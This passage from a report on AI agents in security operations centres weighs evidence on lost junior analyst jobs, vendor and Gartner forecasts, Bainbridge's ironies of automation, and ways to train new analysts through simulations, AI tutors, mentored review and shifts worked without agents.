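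Job advertisements give no clearer evidence. Curry (2026), in *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow*, reports a fall through September 2026. A consortium led by Cisco found that demand for security staff rose 9.5 per cent across the G7 countries in the six months to March, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (2026). The periods and countries differ, and both figures cover all security jobs, not just SOC analysts. The number of advertisements also falls when fewer people resign, even if no posts disappear. The consortium found far fewer advertisements for junior jobs than for senior ones, which is consistent with entry becoming harder but does not show that AI caused it.

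Heimdal, which sells AI triage, told customers that it does not plan to shrink its own SOC team, according to CIO Influence. It said its analysts will investigate harder cases and improve the AI. Heimdal expects trouble for firms that bill for large volumes of human triage, some of which presumably compete with it.

Overall, there is reasonable evidence that junior posts have become harder to get, and very little on how many analysts' jobs AI has removed.

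### What Arctic Wolf and Gartner predict

The boldest forecast comes from Nick Schneider, chief executive of Arctic Wolf, which sells agents. According to Alspach, Schneider said in October 2026 that about 75 per cent of the roles in a SOC could become "almost entirely agentic", with people mainly providing trust and dealing with customers. He based the figure on the company's own analysis of the bare minimum needed to run a SOC, and did not say when the change would happen.

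Automating three out of four roles could affect almost everyone in a SOC or only a few people, because some roles have many more staff than others. A SOC might have twenty people in triage and one who analyses malicious software. Schneider added that the extent would depend on how much each customer trusts the agents. The head of a partner company called the figure realistic, but that company sells Arctic Wolf's services.

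Gartner, a technology research and advisory firm, has made several narrower predictions. Its analyst Pete Shoard gave two in Nation Thailand's *Can security operations ever be fully autonomous?* (2025). Others appear in a Gartner press release (2026), Security MEA's *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028*, and Strike48's *The Roles Required for the AI-Enabled SOC*, a vendor page that quotes a Gartner report.

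| Gartner's prediction | By | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of common SOC tasks become 50 per cent more cost-efficient | 2027 | Nation Thailand |
| SOCs that use AI effectively have 30 per cent fewer incidents that need a person | 2028 | Gartner |
| Security operations teams have 50 per cent more engineers than analysts | 2028 | Strike48 |
| A third of senior security operations posts stay vacant for over a year | 2028 | Security MEA |
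| Basic analysis skills erode in 75 per cent of SOC teams | 2030 | Nation Thailand |

The predictions about automation are modest. If all common tasks cost the same and the cost of a quarter of them halved, a SOC would save 12.5 per cent on them. The 30 per cent forecast applies only to SOCs that deploy AI "effectively", so a SOC where agents fail to reduce the work would not be evidence against the forecast. Gartner expects tier 1 to change rather than simply disappear. Strike48's summary describes the triage role as being absorbed into checking cases that AI has handled.

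None of these pages gives a survey, a model or a calculation to support the numbers. Shoard's article bases the forecast of skill loss on the argument that business leaders push for automation to save money, training moves away from learning on the job, and expertise gathers at vendors and outside firms. This is plausible, but the 75 per cent figure is not further evidence for it. Shoard doesn't define how much skill a team must lose to count, so nobody could check the forecast in 2030.

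Shoard also argues that complete automation is impossible because it would need flawless accuracy. That sets too high a standard, since human analysts make mistakes too. A company might accept a fully automated SOC that missed fewer attacks than its staff did.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in 1983 why automation can make human skill more important. Her paper *Ironies of Automation* drew mainly on industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers automated the tasks they understood and left the operators with the rest. The operators therefore had to handle the hardest situations without the daily practice that had once taught them how the plant behaved.

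Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant could rely on skills they had learned by running it manually, but their successors would not have those skills. The most reliable systems might therefore need the most investment in training, because people would rarely have to intervene.

SOCs may be at the same early stage. The analysts who used the university's agent had all worked there for at least six months, and they corrected its verdicts using what they knew about how students usually behave. A new analyst who started with the agent might never learn students' habits.

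Unlike plant operators, analysts receive difficult cases from agents every day, so they will keep practising on suspicious activity. But they may lose their sense of what is normal, because the agent closes most of the harmless alerts before they see them. That would make it harder for them to tell when the agent has wrongly classified something as normal.

### How new analysts learn

Analysts have traditionally learned what normal looks like through repetition in Tier 1. A junior analyst works through the same phishing lure dozens of times, as Zorz describes, and eventually notices when something looks different. Students who staff university SOCs, like the one in Florida, can start this practice before their first full-time job.

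Not all of that work was useful training. The Florida analysts spent much of their time copying values between systems, which teaches little about attacks. Hahn, Cherry and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Toss If Perishable* that entry-level analysts depend heavily on fixed procedures, which can discourage them from reasoning for themselves. Analysts might learn more from a few well-chosen cases than from hundreds of routine ones.

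Analysts disagree about whether AI is harming their learning. In the ISC2 survey, 37 per cent said AI had reduced hands-on learning at their workplace and 36 per cent said it had not. About a quarter of Swimlane's respondents said AI had held back their security skills. Of these, 91 per cent found their work more satisfying, compared with 92 per cent of those who said AI had helped them learn, so a manager who asked only about satisfaction would miss the problem.

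Analysts' confidence is also a poor guide to their skill. More than nine in ten of Swimlane's respondents said they could catch a wrong or incomplete AI recommendation, but in Bono's phishing trial, nearly half of the analysts missed a wrong benign verdict.

Cutting junior hiring takes years to affect the supply of senior analysts. Suppose a SOC needs two new senior analysts a year, and one in four juniors reaches that level after four years. The SOC then has to hire eight juniors a year. If it hires only four, it will still get two new seniors a year for the next four years, but only one a year after that. Each employer can also hope to hire seniors trained elsewhere, but this fails if every employer relies on it. Gartner's forecast of vacant senior posts depends on this mechanism.

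Fewer junior posts could also make it harder to keep people. When Crowley asked for the most effective way to retain SOC staff, 24 per cent of respondents named career progression and 14 per cent named money.

### Simulated cases

Practice cases can replace some of the lost experience, and can include attacks that a junior analyst might otherwise wait years to see. Hahn and colleagues tested this approach at the University of South Florida with 25 trainees in five sessions of three or four hours each. The researchers attacked a network of 15 virtual machines and recorded the evidence. One scenario was a data breach using forged login tickets, and the other was a ransomware attack.

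The trainees did not have to learn any security tools. After a short lecture, they received a description of the problem, a map of the network and a list of who could use which systems. They had to ask for each further piece of evidence, and in the first scenario a researcher asked them why they wanted it. At the end they wrote a report, and the researchers explained what had happened.

In the first scenario, 7 of the 16 trainees understood the full attack. Most trainees in both scenarios could find individual clues, but many struggled to put them in order or explain their reasoning in writing. Analysts need both skills to explain a serious incident. Trainees also learned by overhearing one another's discussions, but much of this learning stopped when the researchers moved the requests to a ticketing system for the second scenario.

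The trainees liked the method, and one who had worked in a SOC said it required more independent thought than earlier training. But the study had no comparison group and did not test the same skills before and after, so it does not show how much anyone learned. It also used about one researcher per trainee, which few SOCs could afford.

### AI tutors

AI tutors could provide some of that individual attention cheaply, and they have been tested in stronger experiments, though not on alert work. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly assigned whether they could use AI. On a test without AI immediately afterwards, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points above the others' average of 56.3 per cent. A week later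 they were still 3.9 points ahead.

The benefit lasted for students who used AI to explain things and faded for those who let it write for them. This comparison is weak because students chose how to use AI, and only 9 per cent of the AI users, probably fewer than ten people, mostly had it do the work.

A larger trial found that AI can harm learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with about 1,000 high-school students, in which access to GPT-4 raised scores on maths practice by 48 per cent. On a later exam without it, the same students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had never had access. Their practice scores would have misled their teachers, and a SOC that judges trainees by the cases they close with an agent could likewise overestimate how much they have learned.

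*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (Tompkins, Wasinger and colleagues, 2026), the closest study to security work, followed 309 university students through a semester of hacking exercises. The students had an AI tutor that asked guiding questions and did not have the solutions. Those who began with focused questions completed more of the hardest exercises than those who repeatedly pasted in code and errors, by a margin of 14.3 per cent. Stronger students may have asked better questions, so the questions may not explain the difference. Students also found the tutor less useful as the material became harder, which is when a trainee analyst would most need help.

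### Mentored review and shifts without agents

A trainee can also learn by reviewing an agent's cases with a senior analyst. This adds little work if the SOC already reviews a sample, but seeing the agent's answer first may keep the trainee from learning to find it independently. Juniors are also especially likely to follow a wrong answer, as the least experienced radiologists were in the mammogram experiment.

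Studies of other professions suggest that working with AI can teach experts more than beginners. Contractor and Reyes cite an experiment in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. In another, programmers who had AI help while learning a new code library did much worse when tested without it. A trainee should therefore investigate and write down a verdict before seeing the agent's, then discuss any differences with a mentor, though the evidence for this order is indirect.

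Having analysts work some shifts without agents would preserve more of the old training. Bainbridge similarly suggested that plant operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Gartner's analysts recommend regular manual verification as part of training, according to Security MEA. Both recommendations are based on experience rather than on trials with security analysts.

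Working some alerts by hand need not take much extra time. In the earlier example of a SOC with 1,000 alerts a week, working 50 of them by hand would take about 8 hours, but analysts would have spent almost 5 of those hours anyway, on cases that the agent escalated. The SOC should choose the 50 at random, so that trainees see ordinary activity as well as attacks. It should also run the agent on the same alerts, but hide its verdicts from everyone until the analysts have finished. Where a trainee and the agent disagree, a senior analyst can find out which was wrong.
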